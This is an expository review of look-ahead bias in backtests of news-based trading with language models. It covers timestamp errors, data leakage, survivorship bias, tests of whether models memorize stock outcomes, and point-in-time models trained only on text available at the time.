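These rules only work if the time stamps are right. Many web pages give a date without a time, and software often fills in midnight. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) reconstructs a missing period of GDELT, a database of world news. In the reconstruction, 15.7% of the records have only a date, and most of those are stamped midnight UTC, which in summer is 8:00 p.m. the day before in New York. An article from Wednesday afternoon then looks like Tuesday evening's news, and a backtest trades it at Wednesday's open, hours before it was published.

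*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) found that web pages from premium publishers were less likely than others to have a time exact to the minute. Among the 7,553 pages it studied, the share with such a time was 33.3% for premium publishers and 58.4% for the rest.

Stories that editors update under the original time stamp are harder to spot. The safest source is an archive that saved every version as it came out. If only the final version survives, a backtest should not use it before the time of the last update.

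When a headline's timing is unclear, Wang assumes that the news came late. A headline with a date but no time counts from the end of that day. A time without a time zone counts as New York time, so if it was really UTC, the headline enters the backtest four or five hours late. This can understate what a fast trader would have earned, but it doesn't create false profits.

### Articles that report the price move

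Some headlines report part of the return that the model is supposed to predict. If "Acme jumps 8% on takeover talk" appears at 2:00 p.m. and the return is measured from the previous close, that return includes the 8%. The model learns that "jumps" predicts a rise, and its score improves because the headline has already reported the rise.

Lopez-Lira and Tang dropped headlines that only report a price move. Wang used GPT-5.6 Luna to separate new facts from commentary and price recaps, and gave it only the headline. This restriction matters because labels that a data vendor adds later may reflect how the price moved.

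Filtering out articles that mention the stock's price may miss others that were written only because the price moved. For example, "What is going on at Acme?" is a likely headline after a sudden fall. Measuring the return from after publication handles both kinds of article.

### The same event in training and test

In many machine-learning projects, researchers assign examples to training and test sets at random. This works badly for news because several outlets cover the same event. If 80% of articles go into the training set and five articles cover one merger, then when one of the five is in the test set, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one of the other four is in the training set. All five are about the same stock on the same day and so usually have the same return, which means the model only has to recognize the story to predict the test article's return.

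Xue and colleagues compared random splits with splits by date on 49,799 articles, most of them from 2025. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to score predictions of the direction of the next day's return.

| Model | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT embeddings with logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| FinBERT trained further on the task | 0.112 | 0.064 |
| MiniLM embeddings with a random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.178 | 0.033 |
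| Word counts and 31 other features with boosted trees | 0.076 | 0.012 |

Flexible models gain most from a random split because they can memorize individual stories and the mood of particular weeks. The split also changes which model looks best. The random forest has by far the highest score in the first column, but its score in the second is about half of FinBERT's.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the market also changes between the training months and the later test months. Random splits don't explain the high early scores in this field either. Xue and colleagues write that earlier studies typically used random or weakly controlled splits, and they cite the 64.2% accuracy of Ding and colleagues as an example of the field's optimism, but Ding and colleagues split their data by date.

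One group of researchers found a signal in news about mergers and acquisitions, with an MCC of 0.138 on 786 later articles. The MCC fell to 0.068 when they added two more recent months to the training data, which should have helped, and the signal was absent in US news from 2009 to 2020. The word that contributed most to predictions of a rise was "december", probably because many deals closed in December 2024. The researchers also give two definitions of the return window for after-hours news. One of them, from the close to the next open, includes a price move that no trader could have captured.

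Splitting by date separates most duplicates, but removing them can introduce timing errors. If a program keeps only the fullest version of a story, it can delete a morning article because of one published that afternoon. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) avoids this by comparing each article only with those published about the same company in the previous five trading days.

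### Overlapping return windows

When forecasts cover several days, training labels can include returns from the test period even if the data are split by date. Suppose each position lasts five trading days and the test period starts on a Monday. An article from the Thursday before leads to a purchase at Friday's open and a sale at the open a week later, so four of the five days in its return fall in the test period. A test article from Monday, with the stock bought at Tuesday's open, shares three of those days. If a rumor lifts the stock during the shared days, the model is trained on the same rise that later counts as a correct prediction in the test.

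To prevent this, researchers drop every training article whose position would still be open when the test period begins, which leaves a gap of about a week in this case. Xue and colleagues credit López de Prado (2018) with formalizing the method as purged cross-validation. In purged cross-validation, the test block can lie in the middle of the data, so it may need a gap on both sides.

Overlapping returns also make a test look larger than it is. A year of daily forecasts of five-day returns gives about 250 results but covers only about 50 separate weeks, so a standard error that treats the 250 results as independent is far too small.

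### Stocks chosen with hindsight

A backtest that starts from today's list of large companies uses hindsight, because it includes only companies that did well enough to be on the list. Wang's benchmark consists of 56 stocks of today's large companies. An equal investment in each returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

The agents' trades show how easily this can be mistaken for skill. In the 20 trading days after a decision, the stocks they bought beat the fund by 1.01% on average, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%.

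A test should use the list of stocks as it stood on each date, including companies that later failed or merged. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, repeatedly selects stocks by their past trading volume, so a company enters the test only once it trades heavily enough.

### Scaling, smoothing and vocabulary

Before training, researchers usually rescale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Computing these from the whole sample uses future data, but the harm can be tiny. Zhang and colleagues found that doing so changed their complex models' average Sharpe ratio by 0.09 in the United States and −0.01 in China. For ridge regression the change was zero to two decimal places, because rescaling an input in the same way for every stock hardly alters the order of the stocks.

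Scaling that differs by stock is much more dangerous. For example, Feng and colleagues divide each price by the stock's highest price over the whole period.

Smoothing can cause even larger errors. When Zhang and colleagues also included the next three days in their moving averages, the Sharpe ratio for ridge regression on five-day US returns rose from 0.68 to about 20.

Choosing the vocabulary is the text equivalent of scaling. A researcher who lists the most common words of 2015 to 2025 but trains on 2015 to 2019 gives the model an entry for "covid". This does little harm by itself, since the model can't learn a useful weight for a word that never appears in the training data. Choosing words by how well they predicted returns over the whole sample is a serious leak, because it uses the test returns directly. Fitting each of these steps on the training period alone prevents these errors.

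### Planting leaks to test the checks

Statistical tests that correct for having tried many strategies don't detect leakage. Gencay built a strategy that deliberately used future data. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every such test. The tests detect results that luck could explain, but a leak produces high returns reliably.

A more direct check for leaks of future data is to change the data after a chosen day and see whether anything the agent received up to that day changes. Wang did this by replacing all later prices and headlines with random ones and replaying the backtest. The check missed 12 of 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were at fixed points in the period, because the agents traded only every fifth day and a one-day leak shows up only on a trading day. It caught all 48 once the chosen days were moved to trading days.

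### Market exposure mistaken for stock picking

Even a backtest without leaks can reward an agent for something other than choosing stocks well. The S&P 500 fund lost 18.6% in 2022. A portfolio split evenly between the fund and Treasury bills would have lost about half as much, beating the market by about nine percentage points without picking any stocks.

To separate the two, researchers regress the portfolio's daily return on the market's:

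R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + style terms + noise

R_f is the return on Treasury bills, and β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The style terms do the same for groups of stocks, such as small companies or recent winners. Alpha (α) is the remaining average return, which stock selection could explain.

Wang applied this to 91 backtests of agents built on six language models, in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median backtest, and no alpha was statistically significant. A single backtest is weak evidence, since its alpha would have to be around 14% a year to be distinguishable from noise. The average alpha across all 91 is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades did about as well as randomly chosen stocks from the same sector on the same day.

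Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *From Knowing to Doing* with ten agents that traded Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026 using only price data. Stock selection reduced the returns of nine agents and added 0.2 percentage points to the return of the tenth. For the agent with the highest return, the market contributed 41.8 points and style contributed 29.2, while stock selection subtracted 0.7.

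Neither study tests small US stocks, where Lopez-Lira and Tang found nearly all of their drift. Their long-short portfolio cancels much of the market's effect but can still have style exposure, for example if the short side holds more small companies than the long side.

### How much studies disclose

Readers can rarely check for these errors because papers leave out the details. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of trading systems built on language models and recorded what each one reported. For each question, they left out the studies to which it did not apply.

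| What the study should report | Studies assessed | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available and when trades took place | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Model versions and knowledge cutoffs, or another control for memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How and when the stocks or other assets were chosen | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |

The standard for full marks is strict, since a study has to meet it in every experiment it applies to. Xu and colleagues also picked the 18 studies by hand, so the counts can't be extended to the whole field. A missing detail doesn't prove that a backtest leaked, but some disclosures do reveal a leak. For example, the portfolios of FinCon, one of the reviewed agents, could include only stocks with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined, and nobody could have known which stocks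 would qualify when the test began.

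## Tests of whether a language model remembers the outcome

Correct time stamps and entry prices don't prevent a language model from using what it learned in training about how a stock moved. On July 28, 2020, Eastman Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day its stock rose by about 318%, and the press covered the episode for months. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its ticker and the date July 29, 2020, without a headline, and asked whether the closing price went up or down. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

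Llama 3.3's training text runs to December 2023. Articles written after July 29 mention Kodak's loan and the jump in its stock together, and learning to predict the next word in them strengthens the model's link between "Kodak", "loan" and words like "surged". If a researcher then shows the model the original headline and asks whether it is good news, the same weights produce the answer. An answer of "good" may reflect what a large loan does for a company or what the later articles reported, and the researcher can't tell which from the answer alone.

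Checks for timing errors can't detect whether a model remembers the outcome, because the headline contains nothing from the future. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify its tone as optimistic, while a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might classify it as negative. This hindsight can bias sentiment scores, but it usually doesn't affect simple extraction, such as listing the names and figures in an article.

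They also measured how much GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, can recall. Its answers for the S&P 500's closing level on a given day were off by an average of 0.61% for 1990 to September 2023. For later dates they were off by 17% and almost always too low, presumably because the model repeated old levels of a rising index. For single stocks since 2014, its month-end prices were off by 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. It got the direction of the month's move right 79.5% of the time for the largest companies and 48.6% for the smallest. Memory is therefore a bigger threat to backtests on large companies than on the small ones where Lopez-Lira and Tang found their drift.

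### Asking with only the date

The question about Kodak is the basis of a general test. It allows three answers, "up", "down" and "unknown", and tells the model to choose "unknown" if it doesn't recall that day. Gao and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer and define

Lookahead Propensity (LAP) = P(up) + P(down)

For Kodak, LAP is close to 1. A model that put 0.5 on "up" and 0.5 on "down" would also score 1, so LAP measures how likely the model is to give a direction, right or wrong.

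LAP averaged 0.41 across 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. It was about 0.88 in 2020, a year of heavy coverage and violent price moves. In 2024, just after the training cutoff, every value was below 0.0001. The question hadn't changed, so the drop is strong evidence that LAP depends on what was in the training text.

To test whether the model recalls the right direction, they regressed the next day's return on P(up) − P(down), the recalled direction. It predicted returns only in the half of the sample with higher LAP, and the relation is weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in the recalled direction is associated with a return 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3% of a standard deviation of returns. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.03 and, for normally distributed variables, a hit rate of about 51%. The regression removes each day's average return,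 so it doesn't measure whether the model remembers how the whole market moved. Even so, Kodak is an extreme case, and on most days a confident answer is little better than a guess.

The main test asks whether the model's reading of headlines works better where LAP is high. The regression is

return = company average + date average + φS + ηLAP + δ(S × LAP) + noise,

where S is the model's reading of the headline (1 for good, 0 for neutral, −1 for bad) and the return runs from one close to the next. The effect of S is φ when LAP is 0 and φ + δ when LAP is 1. The estimates are 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ, which is 3.6 standard errors above zero. A good headline rather than a neutral one therefore goes with an extra 0.14 percentage points of return where the model recalls nothing, and 0.30 points where it is certain.

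A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP (0.415) raises the signal's effect by 0.415 × 0.162 = 0.067 percentage points, about 32% of the 0.209-point effect estimated in a regression without LAP. The average LAP is almost the same, at 0.414, so the average effect would also fall by about 0.067 points if LAP were zero for every headline. Taken at face value, this means that about a third of the signal's predictive power came from memory and the rest from the headlines.

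### What the interaction proves

That reading depends on a model of how memory enters a forecast. Gao and colleagues write the forecast as

forecast = μ + γLε

Here μ is the return that the news justifies, and ε is the surprise that nobody could have known. L is how much of the surprise the model has memorized, with LAP standing in for it, and γ is how far memory leaks into the forecast. If σ² denotes a variance, the slope from regressing actual returns on the forecast is

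slope = (σ²_μ + γLσ²_ε) / (σ²_μ + γ²L²σ²_ε)

With no leakage, γ is 0 and the slope is 1 at every level of memory, so the interaction δ is 0. With partial leakage, the forecast contains only a fraction of a surprise that the return later reflects in full, so the slope exceeds 1 wherever L is positive. A positive δ therefore suggests that γ is above 0, but it doesn't measure how large γ is.

*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) considers a model with perfect memory, whose forecast equals the return. The formula then gives a slope of 1, the same as with no memory, so the test finds nothing in a sample that mixes perfectly remembered days with forgotten ones. The June 2026 version of the study rules this case out by assumption and also assumes that the slope never falls as LAP rises. The second assumption is strong because, if news explains 1% of the variance of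 returns, the slope peaks when γL is only 1/11 and then falls, so the test can miss heavy leakage.

This problem mostly affects forecasts stated as returns. For a signal that can only be 1, 0 or −1, perfect memory would raise the slope to the average size of a daily move, which is more than one percentage point in this sample. The estimate at a LAP of 1 is only 0.30, so even where the model is certain, it mostly either hasn't memorized the outcome or doesn't use it.

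False alarms are the more serious concern. The proof assumes that surprises are equally large at high and low LAP, but they probably aren't, since LAP peaked in 2020. Suppose the model reads all headlines equally well, but stocks with high LAP move twice as much. The signal's effect on returns would then be twice as large for those stocks even if the model remembered nothing. Subtracting each date's average return doesn't fix this, because it leaves the size of the moves unchanged. He makes a similar point about prominence: high LAP tends to go with large companies, crises and heavy news coverage, any of which could change how well headlines predict returns.

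Gao and colleagues answer with the 2024 headlines, where the interaction is not statistically significant. But the test has little power. LAP varied only by millionths that year, so the estimated δ is very large, about 10,172. They dismiss its size as a numerical artifact. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of LAP in 2024 gives 0.058 percentage points (standard error about 0.054), nearly the same as the 0.067 before the cutoff. The 7,568 headlines are too few to show whether the extra effect disappeared. If tiny differences in LAP still track a company's prominence, prominence could explain the results in both periods.

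The signal also predicted returns better after the cutoff than before it. Its standalone effect was 0.436 points in 2024, against 0.209 earlier, a difference of more than three standard errors. Leaked outcomes should have made the signal look stronger in the earlier period. 2024 may have been an unusually good year for this signal, or some of the model's memorized information may make its predictions worse.

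A more direct test would compare the model's forecast for the full headline with its forecast for the same headline without the company's name and the date. If the model remembers the outcome, the difference between the two forecasts should lean toward the direction it gives from the date alone. This comparison would also help with another weakness, that a headline may trigger a memory that a bare date does not. He proposes this test, and also proposes repeating the recall question with wrong dates and wrong companies.

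### Hiding the company's name

Researchers had already been removing names for another purpose, to make backtests on old headlines usable. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced each company's name, and up to 20 of its products and services, with "Blahblahblah". They had GPT-3.5 rate the original and altered headlines, and backtested trades based on each set of ratings. They used two collections of headlines, one gathered from the web that covers 6,723 companies of all sizes, and one from Thomson Reuters that covers companies in the S&P 500.

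| Long-short return per day, in basis points, before costs | Original headlines | Names removed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web headlines, January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web headlines, October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

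GPT-3.5's training text ends in September 2021, so it could have memorized outcomes only in the first two rows. Removing company names raised returns in those rows. Glasserman and Lin reason that knowing what a stock did next can only help, so the model's other knowledge of the companies must have reduced returns by more than any memorized outcomes raised them. They call this a distraction effect.

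Pfizer's $160 billion bid for Allergan shows how memory of later events could distort a forecast. GPT-3.5 rated the news as bad for Allergan with the name in the headline, citing debt and the difficulty of integration, but as good without it. The stock rose 6%, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. The model may have learned of the eventual failure in training, which would mislead it when forecasting a single day's return.

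The result doesn't show that leakage is harmless, because the comparison measures only the sum of two effects. If leakage raised returns by 5 basis points a day and distraction lowered them by 8, removing names would raise returns by 3, the same as if there were no leakage and distraction reduced returns by 3. In the web collection, removing names raised returns by 23% but also raised their volatility by 19%. The test used a 2023 model, and newer models may recall more.

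The masking was also incomplete. The program found nothing to replace in 22% of the web headlines, and some altered headlines still revealed the company. In one, "Halo Infinite" is delayed and will miss the launch of the new Blahblahblah. A model with information about the video game can easily infer that the company is Microsoft.

Mullins, in joint work with Engelberg, Manela and Vulicevic, uses a more thorough method called entity neutering. A language model masks identifying terms and rewrites the text, and another model tries to name the company. The process repeats until the second model fails. In more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models then named the right company no more often than chance. Among the unidentified articles, sentiment scores from the original and neutered texts agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. If memory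 had driven the original scores, removing the company's identity should have changed more of them. However, the unidentified articles may be those about obscure companies or routine events, where the model had little to remember.

Longer texts are much harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied entity neutering to headlines and to chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to name the company.

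| Masked text, before the cutoff | Company named correctly |
|---|---|
| Earnings calls of Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
| Earnings calls of large companies | 66% |
| Earnings calls of small companies | 31% |
| At least ten headlines from one month, largest tenth of companies | 56% |
| A single headline, largest tenth of companies | 7.5% |
| A single headline, smallest tenth of companies | 0.6% |

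In one case, GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from a statement with every name, number and place masked. The text still mentioned design centers, a retail division and a wholesale backlog. The full procedure was supposed to keep rewriting such a text until another model failed to recognize it, so either the rewriting stopped too early or the checking model was weaker than GPT-4o. In a later blinded test, models also recognized 62% to 74% of the companies despite the masking.

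GPT-4o named the right company from a single headline 7.5% of the time, but it may mostly have guessed famous names rather than recognized the companies. Always naming the company with the most headlines would be right 7.0% of the time, while random guessing among the largest companies would be right 1.4% of the time.

A model can identify a company without recalling its return on a given day. GPT-4o named the right quarter for 93% of Apple's earnings calls, but for under 7% of calls by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. It named the right company from groups of headlines 29% of the time when they were published after its training cutoff, compared with 21% when they were published before it. It can't have memorized the stock returns that followed the later headlines. Still, a model that identifies only the company can lean toward answering "good" because the company did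 well over the following decade, and tests of date recognition would not detect that bias.

Masking a company's name doesn't always hide its identity. "A smartphone maker reported weak China demand in Q4 2018" still points to Apple. Shortening this to "A company reported weak demand" would hide the company, but it would also remove most of the information that helps forecast the stock.

### Telling the model to ignore the future

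An easier approach is to instruct the model to use only what people knew at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in various quarters was above 2.5%. With the instruction only in the system message, which sets the model's general behavior, GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later ones. Without the instruction, it was right only 40% of the time for quarters after its actual training cutoff, though there were only six such quarters.

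With the instruction in the user's message instead, GPT-4o declined to answer for 32 of the 50 quarters after 2010, and its accuracy on the other 18 fell to 67%. Instructions therefore have some effect, which the study's abstract understates. The effect was much smaller for the S&P 500. When each question told the model to use no information from after the previous day, its average error rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%, far below the 17% for days outside its training data.

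A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model followed an instruction to ignore later information, because it can give a wrong answer even when it has memorized the right one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of answers given under such an instruction reveals what a model trained only on earlier text would have said. Retraining a model to forget has the same problem unless researchers can check what it has forgotten. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, suppress chosen facts while the model writes its answer, but they tested this on mergers and airline stock picks, not on return forecasts.

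The proof applies broadly because it assumes almost nothing about how memory works. The recall test supports more conclusions because it assumes more, such as that surprises are equally large at high and low LAP, and those conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions.

### Whether embeddings contain memories

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model's memory of outcomes also affects forecasts built on embeddings, even though these are made without asking the model a question. They computed embeddings of sentences that name an economic indicator and a date but stop before the number, such as one about US growth in the last quarter of 2020. They then fitted a ridge regression to the previous five years of data to predict the missing number. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with actual inflation, compared with 0.33 for a five-year average, and 0.93 with actual unemployment,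 compared with 0.39.

A simpler explanation is that inflation and unemployment change slowly and sentences about neighboring months probably have similar embeddings, so the regression could do well by predicting values close to the most recent ones. A five-year average is a poor benchmark for that. Two other results fit this explanation. Embeddings of the date alone worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.88 for inflation. For economic growth, which varies more from quarter to quarter, the correlation was −0.11, even though GPT-4o recalls growth figures very accurately. Embeddings may still contain memorized outcomes, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

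### Five trading agents before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates backtests, a trading system should do worse on dates after its model's training text ends. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o. They compared the agents' results trading NASDAQ-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, which GPT-4o's training text covers, with their results in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which it doesn't. The market gained 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second.

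All five agents did worse in 2024. Total returns fell by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem), and Sharpe ratios by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCon). FinAgent's declines were within both ranges. An agent that earned 40% in 2021 would still have earned between 11% and 20% in 2024, so these figures don't support Li, Zeng and colleagues' description of the later returns as a "statistical zero".

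Memorization would produce this drop, but comparing two periods can't isolate its effect. Two half-years with the same market return can still differ in which stocks led, how volatile they were, and how profitable it was to trade on news or follow trends. Luck matters too, because a Sharpe ratio estimated from six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. The five declines also aren't independent evidence, because all the agents used the same model and traded the same stocks in the same months.

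Running the same agents on a second model whose training text ends before 2021 would provide the missing control. That model could not have memorized outcomes from either period, so any drop between them would come from the market or from chance. Only the extra drop with GPT-4o would be evidence of memorization. The second model would need to be about as capable as GPT-4o in other respects, and models built without future text are usually much smaller.

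Li, Zeng and colleagues also changed the agents' inputs for ten large stocks, for instance by deleting important events or replacing past prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, which they take as a sign that the agents recite what they remember. But an agent that recommends buying nearly every time would also keep most of its answers, even if it remembered nothing. All the dates fell between January 2022 and June 2023, before the cutoff. Repeating the experiment on dates after the cutoff would help separate the two explanations, because an agent that had relied on memory should respond more to its inputs there.

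## Language models trained only on text available at the time

The comparison of trading agents before and after GPT-4o's cutoff lacked a control, a model that could not have memorized either period. Researchers can build such a model, called a point-in-time model, by training it only on text published up to a given date. If the training text ends in December 2016, the model's forecasts for 2017 can't draw on anything that happened that year. A backtest on old headlines can therefore keep the names and dates.

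### From dated text to a model for each year

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted web pages by the year in which an archiving program saved them. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016. Dating a document too early is the dangerous mistake, because it can let later information into the training text. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) warn that this could happen with a scanned document that has a wrong date.

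Old text is also scarce. He and colleagues had 7 billion tokens for their 1999 models. They trained ChronoBERT, which reads text, on about 70 passes through those tokens, and ChronoGPT, which generates text, on about ten. They then continued training both models on each new year's text and saved a copy for each year up to 2024. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained PIT-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in chronological order and released a copy for each year from 2013 to 2024. Continuing from the previous year's model saves computation, but later copies have then trained for longer as well as on newer text. Yan and colleagues avoided this by training twelve models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens.

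At this stage a model can only continue a text. Researchers train it further on example questions and answers so that it can answer whether a headline is good news, but public collections of these examples often contain recent facts. For *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to check each example for knowledge from after 1999, and kept the 425,000 that it classified with full confidence as having none. Kelly and colleagues kept examples without facts tied to a date, mostly mathematics, programming and formatting exercises.

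Yan and colleagues had a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write roughly 60,000 question-answer pairs for each year from that year's documents. A script rejected any pair containing a word that was neither in the document nor on a list of pronouns, conjunctions and similar words. Hindsight could still affect which documents and facts the current models picked, but probably not much.

### Checking the cutoff

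The usual check measures how well a model predicts text from different years. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token of a text before reading it, and T is the number of tokens. If every probability is 1/20, the perplexity is 20. When Yan and colleagues ran their 2020 model on company headlines from 2013 to 2024, its perplexity relative to other periods turned upward around 2020 and kept rising.

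He et al. asked their models to complete sentences about US presidents and major events. The instruction-tuned versions of ChronoGPT correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about events before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later events. In *NoLBERT*, Kakhbod and Li (2025) took a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and tested it on words that have since gained a new meaning. For example, one sentence used "token" for a token of gratitude, and another used it for a digital token that gives its owner a vote in an online organization. Across 20 such words, the model gave the word about 16 times as much probability in sentences using the older meaning as in those using the newer one.

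These checks would catch a large batch of later text, but they could easily miss a few misdated articles about one company's merger, which would be enough to spoil a forecast for that stock.

### Future knowledge and language ability

An ordinary model may beat a point-in-time model on the same news because it memorized outcomes, or because it trained on far more text and so interprets the news better. This ambiguity affects a test in which He and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned ChronoGPT, a point-in-time model, with three ordinary models. They prompted each model to label Dow Jones headlines from January 2007 to July 2023 as favorable, unfavorable or unclear, and formed daily long-short portfolios from the labels.

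| Model | Parameters | Future text in training | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using the previous year's copy | 1.5 billion | No | 0.95 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 1.8 billion | Yes | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Yes | 1.76 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 0.38 |

They conclude that at least 54% of the predictability (0.95 divided by 1.76) remains without leakage. This is a reasonable lower bound, because ChronoGPT is almost certainly worse at understanding text than the larger Llama. Qwen, for comparison, was trained on 31 times as much text. But the other 46% could be entirely due to differences in language ability. The smaller Llama was also trained on text from later years, yet its portfolio did much worse than ChronoGPT's.

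More text and larger models narrow the ability gap but do not close it. PIT-4B averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 of about the same size. It roughly matched the version of Gemma with a quarter of the parameters. Kelly and colleagues, however, write that eliminating look-ahead bias reduces performance very little.

### Forecasts from ChronoBERT's embeddings

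The best-known return test of point-in-time models, by He and colleagues (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2026), uses embeddings instead of prompts. They combined all Dow Jones headlines about a stock from one 4 p.m. close to the next and averaged the token vectors into one embedding. Each month they fitted a ridge regression of the next day's return on the embeddings. They then forecast returns using the average coefficients from all earlier months. Each day, their portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. After a first year for fitting, the test ran from January 2008 to July 2023.

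ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT produced Sharpe ratios comparable to Llama 3.1's, although that model has 8 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as ChronoBERT. He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias in this use is modest. They also note that a similar project's best portfolio, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.45, did significantly worse than theirs.

A tie between Llama and a model trained only on text available at the time is more informative than a gap, because Llama has two advantages. Its training text covers most of the test years, and it interprets text better. If it still doesn't perform better, the effects of both advantages are probably small. Ability may matter so little because the regression can learn to correct for a weaker model's quirks. However, a Sharpe ratio estimated from 15 and a half years has a standard error of about 0.25, so there could be a real difference of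 a few tenths even if the two models appear tied.

Comparing copies of the same model removes most of the differences in ability. Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, describes such a test from the journal version of the ChronoBERT study. He et al. replaced the copy trained on text up to the year before the test year with one whose text included the test year, and found no evidence of better portfolios. The latest copy also wasn't the best for every earlier period, which it should have been if future knowledge helped much.

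Future information in an embedding doesn't necessarily help a forecast. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* defines the part of a forecast that comes from look-ahead and points out that this part causes bias only if it is correlated with returns that investors could not have predicted. A language model may have learned that Kodak's stock soared, but a regression on its embeddings applies the same coefficients to every stock, so it can use that information only if the embeddings represent memorized gains similarly across companies.

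Brini ran a more detailed version of the test on 412,248 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Adding embeddings from the model available at the time to price-based forecasts raised the IC for next-day returns from 0.025 to 0.037. Using the 2024 model for every year instead lowered the IC by about 0.002. But the 2024 model improved text-only forecasts of the next quarter's earnings surprise by 0.013 to 0.016. Only two of the 96 comparisons remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, and both were on earnings surprises. Later text probably describes how a business developed far more often than how its stock moved on one day, which would explain the difference, though Brini doesn't test this.

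### Earlier and later copies with prompts

Yan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with prompted models. For 61,290 pairs of a company and a day from 2014 to 2024, they asked the models whether the headline was good, bad or neutral for the stock. They labeled each year's headlines twice, once with the model for the previous year and once with the 2024 model. After removing company and date averages, they estimated how much the next day's return rises with a one-standard-deviation increase in the label. They also ran the test on PIT-4B.

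| Model | Effect, earlier copies | Effect, 2024 copy | Sharpe ratio, earlier copies | Sharpe ratio, 2024 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Training the instruction-tuned DatedGPT on future text raised the effect by 17% and the Sharpe ratio by 14%. The portfolio's average daily return rose more, from 0.73% to 1.02%, but its volatility also increased. The published figures imply that the 2024 model's labels varied less, so it probably labeled more headlines neutral and left fewer stocks in the portfolio. ChronoGPT's labels were too weak to show a clear pattern.

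All four differences in the table have the same sign, but they come from the same headlines and returns, so they aren't independent. For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, the 4.7-point increase is only about one and a half to two standard errors.

The abstract instead highlights a much larger number, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. It comes from the regression

return = β₁s_f + β₂(s_b − s_f) + company and date averages + noise,

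where s_f is the earlier model's label and s_b the 2024 model's. The premium is β₂ (0.472 percentage points) times the standard deviation of the difference between the labels. It measures what the 2024 model's disagreements add to the earlier model's forecast, which is not the same as how much look-ahead inflates a backtest.

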